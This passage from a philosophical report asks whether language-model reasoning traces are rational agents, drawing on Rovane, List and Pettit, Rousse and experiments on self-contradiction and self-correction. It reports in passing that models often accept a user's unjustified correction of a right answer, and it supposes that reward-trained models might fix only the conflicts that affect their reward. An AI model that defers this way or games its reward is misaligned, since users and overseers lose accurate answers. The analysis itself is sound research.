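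Asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered yes in all 25 attempts. Asked the reverse, it answered yes in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but placed the other film before or after that year to suit the question. Each trace was internally consistent. The model could not reliably date *Puratchikkaaran*, and when the researchers asked for the date directly five times, the answers ranged from 1987 to 2013. About a third of the traces expressed uncertainty, but none of the final responses did.

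The researchers counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's general bias towards answering yes or no on that type of question. R1 met these conditions on 0.37% of pairs, compared with 1.23% for V3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met them on 0.04% with a short reasoning budget, 0.25% with a long one and 1.84% without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%.

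The strict conditions exclude many occasional contradictions. Suppose a model is right in seven of ten attempts at one question and all ten at its reverse. Randomly chosen answers to the two questions would contradict each other 30% of the time, but the pair wouldn't count as contradictory. The researchers also estimate that about 2% of their pairs are ambiguous, which is more than the total rate of contradictory pairs for R1 or for Claude with reasoning. In one such pair, R1 compared Carson City with the northern tip of a New Jersey county for one question and with the county's main latitude for the reverse. Ambiguity could explain many of these few cases, though an agent should still use the same reading for both questions.

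Newer models also contradict themselves when the logical form of a question changes. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of questions, each with rewordings such as double negatives and contrapositives. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of families whether reasoning was off or set to high. Reasoning raised the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%, and OpenAI's o4-mini reached 96.9%. The models ran at temperature zero, so most of the inconsistency must come from the wording rather than chance.

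The strongest models seldom contradict themselves when asked a question that is easy for them several times in the same words. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), R1 and GPT-5 each answered 97.4% of 77 questions from the American law-school admission test the same way in all five samples. Small models did so on only 35% to 45% of a larger set of questions. On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 74.0% for consistency, below its accuracy of 80.3%.

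Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how far wrong answers agree. Qwen3 models answered each problem eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, using the same weights. If a problem has n wrong answers and nₐ of them give the particular value a, the chance that two of the wrong answers coincide is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

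If four of eight traces on the invented problem were wrong, three answering 15 and one answering 16, C would be (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 50%. The table gives the average C over problems with at least two wrong answers.

| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers coincide, reasoning off → on | Distinct answers, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 37.9% → 50.9% | 522 → 339 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 29.7% → 48.7% | 542 → 334 |
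| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 14.1% → 26.3% | 292 → 143 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 9.6% → 19.3% | 324 → 152 |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, and the pattern held on problems that were often answered wrong both with and without reasoning. But most pairs of wrong answers to the same AIME problem still contradicted each other.

### Which candidate a contradiction counts against

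If one trace ends in n = 15 and another in n = 18, no revision pass had both answers to reconcile, and Rovane doesn't require separate points of view to agree. The conflict therefore counts against the view that the model (the weights behind every trace) is one agent whose beliefs appear in all of them, but not against the view that each trace is a single agent.

When a reasoning model gives contradictory answers in two separate conversations, the contradiction counts heavily against the view that the model is a single rational agent. A person who holds contradictory beliefs can notice the conflict and respond to it, but neither trace contains the other's answer, so the model can't notice the conflict in either one. If someone pastes both answers into a new conversation, the model may well reject one, but it does so in a third trace, which leaves the first two unchanged.

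Agreement between traces is weak evidence for the model's unity for the same reason. Two copies of a textbook with the same misprint agree, though nobody has checked one against the other. The shared errors in Althoubi's experiment, and the lean towards yes or no that Arcuschin and colleagues found, are tendencies of the weights. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalising models in training for giving the same answer to both questions in a reversed pair. This could make the model more consistent, and so easier for List and Pettit to predict. But the developers would have done the monitoring, so the model would have become more rational without reasoning in Pettit's sense.

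A contradiction inside a trace can't be excused this way. After V3 wrote the prices of the orange and the pear, its later passes had the equation and both prices as input. If those passes form one agent, that agent had everything it needed to find the conflict and is at fault for leaving it in place.

The two kinds of failure overlap when a trace draws on what the network learned in training. A claim that *Puratchikkaaran* came out in 1990 would conflict with the later dates the same weights produce elsewhere if all that knowledge belonged to the trace's point of view. But a network that gives a different date almost every time hardly believes any of them, so the trace is asserting a date without grounds rather than contradicting something it holds.

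### When neglect would count against a commitment

People also leave contradictions unresolved, sometimes for years, and each person is still one agent. Because Rovane's criterion requires only a commitment to rational unity, no rate of unresolved contradictions could by itself show that a trace fails it. A high rate would count against agency on List and Pettit's account, but the rates that Arcuschin and colleagues report for reasoning models are low.

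Which contradictions go uncorrected is more informative than how many do. People mostly overlook a contradiction because they never think of the two beliefs together, because the matter is trivial, or because resolving it would take too long. When someone points out a conflict that matters, a committed person gives up one of the beliefs or at least admits that she hasn't resolved it. If a reasoning trace reflected no commitment, contradictions could go uncorrected as often when the two statements were adjacent as when they were thousands of tokens apart, and as often when the answer depended on them as when it didn't. The reasoning would also continue unchanged after a line that stated the conflict outright. Neither oversight nor lack of effort could explain this pattern.

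An experimenter could test this by adding a neutral line to a trace, such as "The working says that n is a multiple of 6 and that n = 15", and comparing its effect with that of a line joining two compatible statements. In the nearest existing result, Chen and colleagues found that the checks reasoning models make after reaching an answer are mostly shallow and rarely change anything. When they prompted for fuller reflection in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, the models corrected themselves in 43. The original failures in those 43 cases weren't due to a fixed inability, since the models responded when something drew attention to the problem. This is some evidence against the models being indifferent to their errors, but a model that follows instructions might reflect more simply because someone asked it to.

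A model trained on outcome rewards might repair only the conflicts that would lower its reward. This would be hard to interpret, because a student in an exam also leaves untidy working alone once she has the answer, and we wouldn't say that she doesn't care about consistency. To find out whether the model cares, one would have to raise an unrepaired conflict again later, when something depended on it.

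### How much there is to unify in one problem

On Rovane's account, "overall" unity applies even to the invented trace, which contains only a handful of statements, all about n, because an agent with few attitudes has few to reconcile. *ChaosBench-Logic* (2026), a test about the behaviour of dynamical systems, distinguishes a single wrong claim from a failure of the whole set, such as calling the same system both random and deterministic. Two statements are enough for the second kind of failure. Real traces contain far more, since they can run to thousands of tokens and cover several rival approaches.

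But consistency proves less when the set is smaller and more uniform. A spreadsheet that flags any column with a wrong total also keeps a set of numbers consistent. Rovane's cases are demanding because they involve different kinds of considerations, as when her department had to weigh languages against logic. A mathematics problem seldom requires anyone to rank values or give up one aim for another, so it barely tests transitivity. An agent that exists for only one problem is also never held to an earlier commitment that has become inconvenient.

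Marjanović and colleagues found that when R1 is given text that contradicts what it learned in training, its traces acknowledge the conflict, discuss what the user might intend, and then usually go along with the text. These traces draw on something accepted but not given, so a trace's point of view can extend beyond the problem. On moral questions, R1 gave different answers and displayed different values in English and in Chinese. This conflict is between traces, much like the gap between home and school for Rovane's pupil in New York, and it is evidence against a single moral outlook in the model. A question that required one trace to weigh both sets of values would test its unity more than finding n does.

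Presenting evidence in stages can test whether a system stays open to revising its earlier conclusions. Salimi and colleagues gave models 15 to 25 clues about who was behind a series of cyberattacks, spread over four to six turns, and asked them to name the culprit after each turn. The models rarely changed their first answer. The researchers had turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, so the result doesn't show how a reasoning model would do.

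Another test, in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), hid a contradiction among the premises of a task that involved following a chain of inferences. The smaller instruction-tuned models never reported the contradiction and usually followed the chain anyway. The larger reasoning models caught it more often, but far from reliably. Although the premises came from the user, a model that reasons from them in its trace adopts them at least for the length of the task, and Rovane's requirement would apply to them for that long.

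## Whether a trained habit can be a commitment

A model that caught every contradiction in its traces might still not be committed to consistency. Training could have given it a habit of removing contradictions only because traces without them tend to end in correct answers. The fourth question is whether a habit formed this way can be a commitment. Rovane and Pettit developed their accounts for people and groups of people, so applying them to a trace goes beyond what they claim.

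### The argument from reward

One argument against commitment starts from how the model learned to revise:

1. An outcome reward depends on the final answer, so training strengthens whatever leads to right answers.
2. Contradictions in the working often lead to wrong answers, so training strengthens the habit of removing them.
3. The model therefore removes contradictions for the sake of right answers.
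4. Anyone who is consistent only for the sake of something else has no commitment to consistency.

If the argument works, revision is at most a form of truth-seeking, with consistency as a by-product.

But a model need not aim at what training selects for. Evolution favoured pigeons that left offspring, yet a pigeon looking for grain isn't trying to leave offspring. A model receives no reward while it writes a trace, because training updates its weights afterwards. The same reward could produce a model that aims at right answers, one that aims at coherent working, or one that aims at nothing and only continues text in ways that were rewarded before. This also weakens the more optimistic claim that a model rewarded for right answers must be seeking the truth.

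The last step depends on whether consistency is a requirement in its own right, which philosophers dispute. Niko Kolodny doubts that it is. If someone believes both that n is a multiple of 6 and that n = 15, her reasons can't support both beliefs, so at least one is already a mistake. Someone who believed only what her reasons supported would need no further rule against contradiction. On this view, consistency is a by-product in people too, so a model that is consistent for the sake of truth isn't missing any kind of consistency that people have.

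*Reasons and Rationality: The Case of Group Agents* (2015), by Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit, uses groups to argue against theories of this kind. List and Pettit's tenure committee is an example. Its three majority judgments are jointly inconsistent. If the votes are the committee's reasons, it has followed its reasons on every question and still has an inconsistency to correct.

*Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* replies that a group's beliefs should depend on the group's evidence, not on its members' beliefs. The committee would then assess the candidate's publications and teaching record directly, so the problem of combining votes would disappear. Rovane's department does something similar when it pools considerations. The reply applies well to a trace because forward passes have no votes to combine.

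Following the evidence doesn't guarantee consistency, though. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The evidence strongly supports every step, but the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the evidence also supports the conclusion that at least one is probably wrong. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who stands by every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that some are probably wrong.

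Few people would call that author irrational, so strict consistency may be too much to ask. Rovane's requirement that an agent judge in light of everything it thinks can accommodate the case. An agent that considers all 100 steps together has a reason to recheck them, even if it hasn't found a mistake, because one of them may be wrong. A "wait" after a correct step could be a reasonable response to that risk.

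The argument from reward therefore doesn't rule out a commitment. But Rousse argues that a system without an intrinsic orientation towards truth could notice an inconsistency and settle it in whatever way was easiest. DeepSeek-V3 did something like this when it changed the banana's price from −$60 to $60 and kept the equation that had produced the negative number. Rousse blames much of this lack of commitment on training that rewards deference to users. That criticism applies less to R1-Zero, because its reward came from a rule-based checker that agreeableness couldn't influence.

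### What the bookkeeper has besides a habit

Habits and commitments don't exclude each other, though another argument holds that they do, because revision is a habit, a habit is a disposition, and Rovane denies that commitments are dispositions. She denies only that a commitment is nothing more than a disposition, and committed people have dispositions too. A bookkeeper who learned as an apprentice to add every column twice, once downwards and once upwards, may do it without thinking after twenty years. The habit is how she honours her commitment to accurate books, and she would honour it less reliably if she had to decide each time whether to check. Rousse likewise doesn't require constant deliberation, only that people can defend or revise their attitudes when a question arises.

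It also makes little difference that other people instilled the habit. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that AI systems above a certain threshold of autonomy are agents distinct from their designers. He compares them to adults, whose parents did much to shape them but don't perform their actions.

The bookkeeper's commitment shows in how she responds to criticism. If a colleague points out that adding a column twice can't catch a figure entered in the wrong column, she changes her method. If he wrongly says her total is off, she checks it and stands by it. Rousse observes that current language models often accept a user's correction at once, even when their original answer was right and the user gave no reason for the correction. A system that treated its answers as commitments would sometimes defend them or ask for evidence.

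A fair test would therefore use both justified and unjustified objections, and measure how much more often the model gives way to the justified ones. The closest result so far comes from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, who told small models to reconsider their answers. The models changed some right answers to wrong ones, so they sometimes gave way when nothing was wrong. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted only the wrong answers that the models corrected, not those they replaced with other wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models gave way when the criticism was justified.

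A commitment should also extend to new cases. The bookkeeper would not need separate training to notice that the office calendar has two meetings in the same room at the same time. Tsui found that self-correction extends to new cases to some extent, since fine-tuning Llama on mostly non-mathematical traces made it better at correcting mathematical errors. But the mathematical and non-mathematical errors both occur in answers to questions, so the result doesn't show whether the habit would extend to conflicting plans or promises.

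When the bookkeeper discovers that she entered the rent twice, she corrects the total and then the tax estimate she based on it. A model correcting its reasoning has a similar task. Suppose that in the invented trace, the model had drawn two conclusions from n = 15 before the "Wait", that n² = 225 and that n is divisible by 3. Once it changes n to 18, it should drop the first conclusion but keep the second, which also follows from n being a multiple of 6. If it replaced only the 15, it would still hold the false claim that n² = 225, and if it discarded everything after the mistake, it would lose the true claim about divisibility.

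Programs called truth-maintenance systems handle this by recording which statements support each conclusion. A standard reasoning model has no such separate record. The results stored for the 15 and the 225 remain available to later passes, which have to work out from the text what the correction affects. An experimenter could plant the error and its two consequences, wait for the model to correct n, and then ask a question that requires n². If the model used 225, the correction would have changed only the statement about n.

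A truth-maintenance system would pass that test, and hardly anyone would say it was committed to anything. Rousse mentions such systems as relevant research but doesn't consider them sufficient. These tests can show that a habit is too crude to be a commitment, but a habit that passes them might still not be one.

According to Rousse, what is missing is normative revision, as opposed to causal updating. A model that replies "You are right, I was mistaken" has responded appropriately to the conversation. But it has withdrawn a commitment only if it replied that way because the commitment turned out to be false, and Rousse thinks this requires more than the falsehood causing the reply.

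But the bookkeeper's corrections have causes too. We say she changed a figure because it was wrong if she would have left a correct figure alone. Experimenters can test a model for the same pattern by comparing its responses to justified and unjustified objections. If Rousse's "because" requires something that doesn't affect anyone's behavior, observation can't establish it for the bookkeeper either. Rousse could reply that the bookkeeper's colleagues can ask her next year why she changed the figure, and she will still take responsibility for the change.

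Lack of persistence is one of Rousse's main reasons for concluding that current language models clearly aren't answerable for what they write. A model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, and developers retrain models, restore earlier versions and run many copies at once. This counts heavily against the model as a lasting subject, but much less against a single trace as an agent in Rovane's sense. On her view, an agent's project determines its extent, and a trace's statements remain available until the problem is finished.

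### Effort and the functional test

Rovane also says that rational unity is a product of effort and will, which is hard to apply to a trace. Length is a poor measure of effort, because R1 can write thousands of tokens that only confirm an answer. In Rovane's example, a child who is saving money exercises will by resisting an impulse. The closest equivalent in a trace may be dropping an answer that the network was about to give, as R1 did in the Python question. But one can also describe this as a weaker tendency giving way to a stronger one. Rovane would care whether the stronger tendency was open to correction too.

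List and Pettit's account of agency doesn't require effort. In his paper on AI, List keeps their three conditions for agency: representations, goals and a capacity to act on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List treats such predictive success only as evidence that the system meets the three conditions. A system could therefore produce a trace that reads like an agent's reasoning without being an agent.

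Boppana and colleagues' probes give some evidence that R1 represents its likely answer before stating it. The evidence that it has goals is weaker, since a model could solve mathematics problems either by aiming at right answers or by continuing the text in a way that usually produces them. Without tools, a model can only add text during a trace. List himself suggests that some systems with limited capacities are better understood as advanced tools than as agents.

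List argues that some groups really are agents. If the best explanation of something requires us to treat it as an agent, he says, we are provisionally justified in believing that it is one. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. List also allows that a group agent's members may disagree deeply.

The competing explanation for a reasoning trace is that the model reproduces a style of writing. A style that ignored errors would not explain why OLMo-3 wrote "wait" much more often after planted errors than after correct steps, but a simple error detector, which isn't an agent, would. To show that the explanation requires agency, one would need to show that treating the model as trying to find n explains a wide range of its behaviour, such as when it rechecks a step, changes its method or gives up an answer, and that a list of separate mechanisms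 doesn't.

The same results can count differently on the two accounts. In the experiment by Kou and colleagues, the model that lost its planted "Wait" became more reliable, which is what List and Pettit look for, but on Rovane's account its traces gave no more evidence that it treated mistakes as failures. R1-0528's unrepaired errors on the AIME problems count against its reliability, but not against a commitment if the model treated the faults it found as faults.

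Other writers on agency in language models also disagree about what to look for. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue against treating agents built on language models as normal agents, because such agents inherit problems like hallucination and unpredictability from the underlying models. Their objection is mainly about reliability. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, seek a position between inflationary and deflationary accounts, and hold that we need a detailed explanation of the models' architecture to judge whether they are agents. Ward, in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes necessary conditions for personhood that concern agency, theory of mind and self-awareness, and finds the evidence about current systems "surprisingly inconclusive".

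Rousse reports that Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have both speculated that a system might be competent with norms without having conscious experience. This fits Rovane's view that a deliberative point of view doesn't depend on a single consciousness.

### Whether the agent has to come first

If a collection of parts becomes an agent by making itself consistent, it may seem that it must already be an agent to do so. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises this objection against Pettit:

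1. On Pettit's account, a collective becomes an agent by reasoning about its own judgments and correcting them.
2. Reasoning is something an agent does intentionally, so either the members or the group must do it.
3. The members can't do it as their own joint action, because in serving the group's rationality they act as parts of its machinery.
4. If the group does it, the group is already an agent.

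To support the third step, Townsend imagines someone who wants to discover by accident that their partner is having an affair. They can wish for this but can't intend it, because the discovery wouldn't be accidental if they played any part in bringing it about. Townsend thinks members are in a similar position when they try to create a group agent, since the required action is the group's, not their own.

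The analogy is doubtful for the tenure committee. C can deliberately change her vote to make the committee's judgments consistent, and knowing why doesn't defeat her purpose. Szigeti would call this C's own reasoning about the group. For a trace, however, the third step is true for the simpler reason that forward passes have no intentions, so they can't jointly decide to become an agent.

Pettit says that group agents are "made, not born", but the passes don't have to establish how they work together, because training has already done so before a trace begins. Townsend grants that procedures such as the straw vote could help to sustain a group agent if one could simply come into existence. Pettit would find that mysterious for a group, but there is nothing mysterious about how training produces a network. Training therefore removes the circularity, although it also makes a trace look more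 like Pettit's pigeon, which owes its rationality to its design.

Rovane's requirement of effort seems to rule out a ready-made unity. But training gives the network only a general capacity, so a new conflict, such as one between n = 15 and n being a multiple of 6, still has to be resolved in the trace. On Rovane's account, the first acts of unifying need only such a capacity.

Townsend raises another difficulty that is more serious for a trace. A television station asks three viewers whether diving should replace one of two programmes. Two want it to, but two oppose dropping the first programme and two oppose dropping the second. The majority views can't all be satisfied, yet the viewers have nothing to correct, because the decision serves the station's purpose, not theirs. If they pooled their money and bought the station, they would have to resolve the inconsistency.

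A user wants to know n, and DeepSeek wanted a model that could find it. If those are the only purposes involved, a contradiction in the trace is a problem for the user and DeepSeek, not for the passes. The passes differ from the viewers, who answered separately, because later passes have to work from what earlier ones wrote. But an uncorrected 15 hinders later passes only if the trace is aimed at finding n, so this objection still depends on the weak evidence for goals.

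Townsend also notes that treating someone as trustworthy can make them trustworthy, and that treating a collective as having a purpose might work similarly. Something comparable may happen in training. DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's outputs as attempts to solve problems from the start, when the model solved few of them, and the outputs became much better attempts. This would explain how a purpose could begin outside a system and become its own, but it doesn't show whether that has happened.

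Townsend tentatively concludes that a group's standing as an agent may depend partly on whether others recognise it as one. If recognition is necessary, the assistant in the conversation would be a better candidate for agency than the sequence of passes behind one trace, because people address the assistant and often don't see its reasoning.

### Several voices in one trace

So far this report has treated the "Wait" in a trace as a possible case of one agent correcting itself. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) instead describe reasoning models as simulating a discussion among several perspectives. They collected traces for 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction following from DeepSeek-R1-0528, QwQ-32B and four ordinary models, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four kinds of conversational behaviour. The table shows, in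 percentage points, how much more common each kind was in the reasoning models than in ordinary models from the same families, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace.

| Behaviour | R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question and answers it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifts to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Sets perspectives in conflict | no figure in the main text | +29.3 |
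| Reconciles conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each trace contained, described their personalities and expertise, and assigned every token to one of them. It found five perspectives in a trace on a chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions, but only one in V3's trace on a creative writing task. To validate the method, Kim and colleagues had Gemini analyse 1,196 human debates with the speaker labels removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true numbers (0.86), and when there were two speakers it assigned 82% of tokens to the right one.

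This shows that Gemini can tell different people apart, but not how many speakers it would find in one person's notes on a hard problem. She might also propose an idea boldly, criticise it sharply and then try something else, and a judge looking for speakers could count her as three.

The definitions create a similar problem. Kim and colleagues count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, and "Wait, 15 is odd", from the invented trace, would probably count too. The same sentence counts whether several voices are correcting one another or one agent is correcting itself, so an increase in such conflicts can't show which is happening. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

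They also tested whether conversational behaviour helps. In a small model fine-tuned on R1's output, they strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Accuracy on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening the feature instead lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results and backtrack more. Trying many combinations helps in Countdown, so the gain could come from a longer or more varied search, even without distinct voices.

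In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with a reward for right answers and correct format. Over 250 steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common in its reasoning, although the reward didn't favour them. They also fine-tuned one copy of the model on dialogues and another on monologues about the same problems before reinforcement learning. After 40 steps, the copy trained on dialogues had reached about 38% and the copy trained on monologues 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B the gap was larger, at 40% and about 18% after 150 steps. A conversational format seems to help small models learn, but it could do so without containing separate points of view, just as students can learn from a dialogue written by a single author.

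Reconciliation hardly increased during this training, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign that the approaches compete instead of combining. The traces could still be unified, because dropping a wrong proposal resolves a conflict as well as synthesis does. Suppose a model has to reach 32 using all of 25, 30, 3 and 4. One voice proposes 25 + 4 + 3, another objects that this leaves out the 30, and the model then finds (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The two voices have nothing to reconcile, because the first proposal was wrong.

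On Rovane's account, one voice can correct another whether or not the two belong to a single agent. If the voice that proposed 25 + 4 + 3 abandons it and reasons from the objection, the objection has become part of the point of view from which the trace continues. Oppenheimer's scientists reasoned together in this way, although they spoke in turn. If the first voice instead kept defending its sum while the other kept rejecting it, and the trace stopped with the last speaker, the trace would contain a disagreement that nobody had to settle.

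The voices exist only as patterns in one text, and the same network writes all of them. Attributing the reasoning to them would require evidence that each has attitudes of its own. Szigeti's objection to group reasoning would become relevant again if the voices were real reasoners, because he could then attribute all the reasoning to them and none to the whole.

Experimenters could look for that evidence by adapting the method of Bogdan and colleagues, who blocked later passes from using particular sentences. They could assign each line of a trace to a voice, then compare how a voice's next lines change when its own earlier lines are blocked and when another voice's objections are blocked. If each voice depended mainly on its own lines, the trace would contain something like the clusters that Roelofs would treat as smaller agents. If the proposing voice depended just as much on the other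 voice's objections as on its own lines, the voices would be sharing their reasons as Rovane requires of a single point of view.
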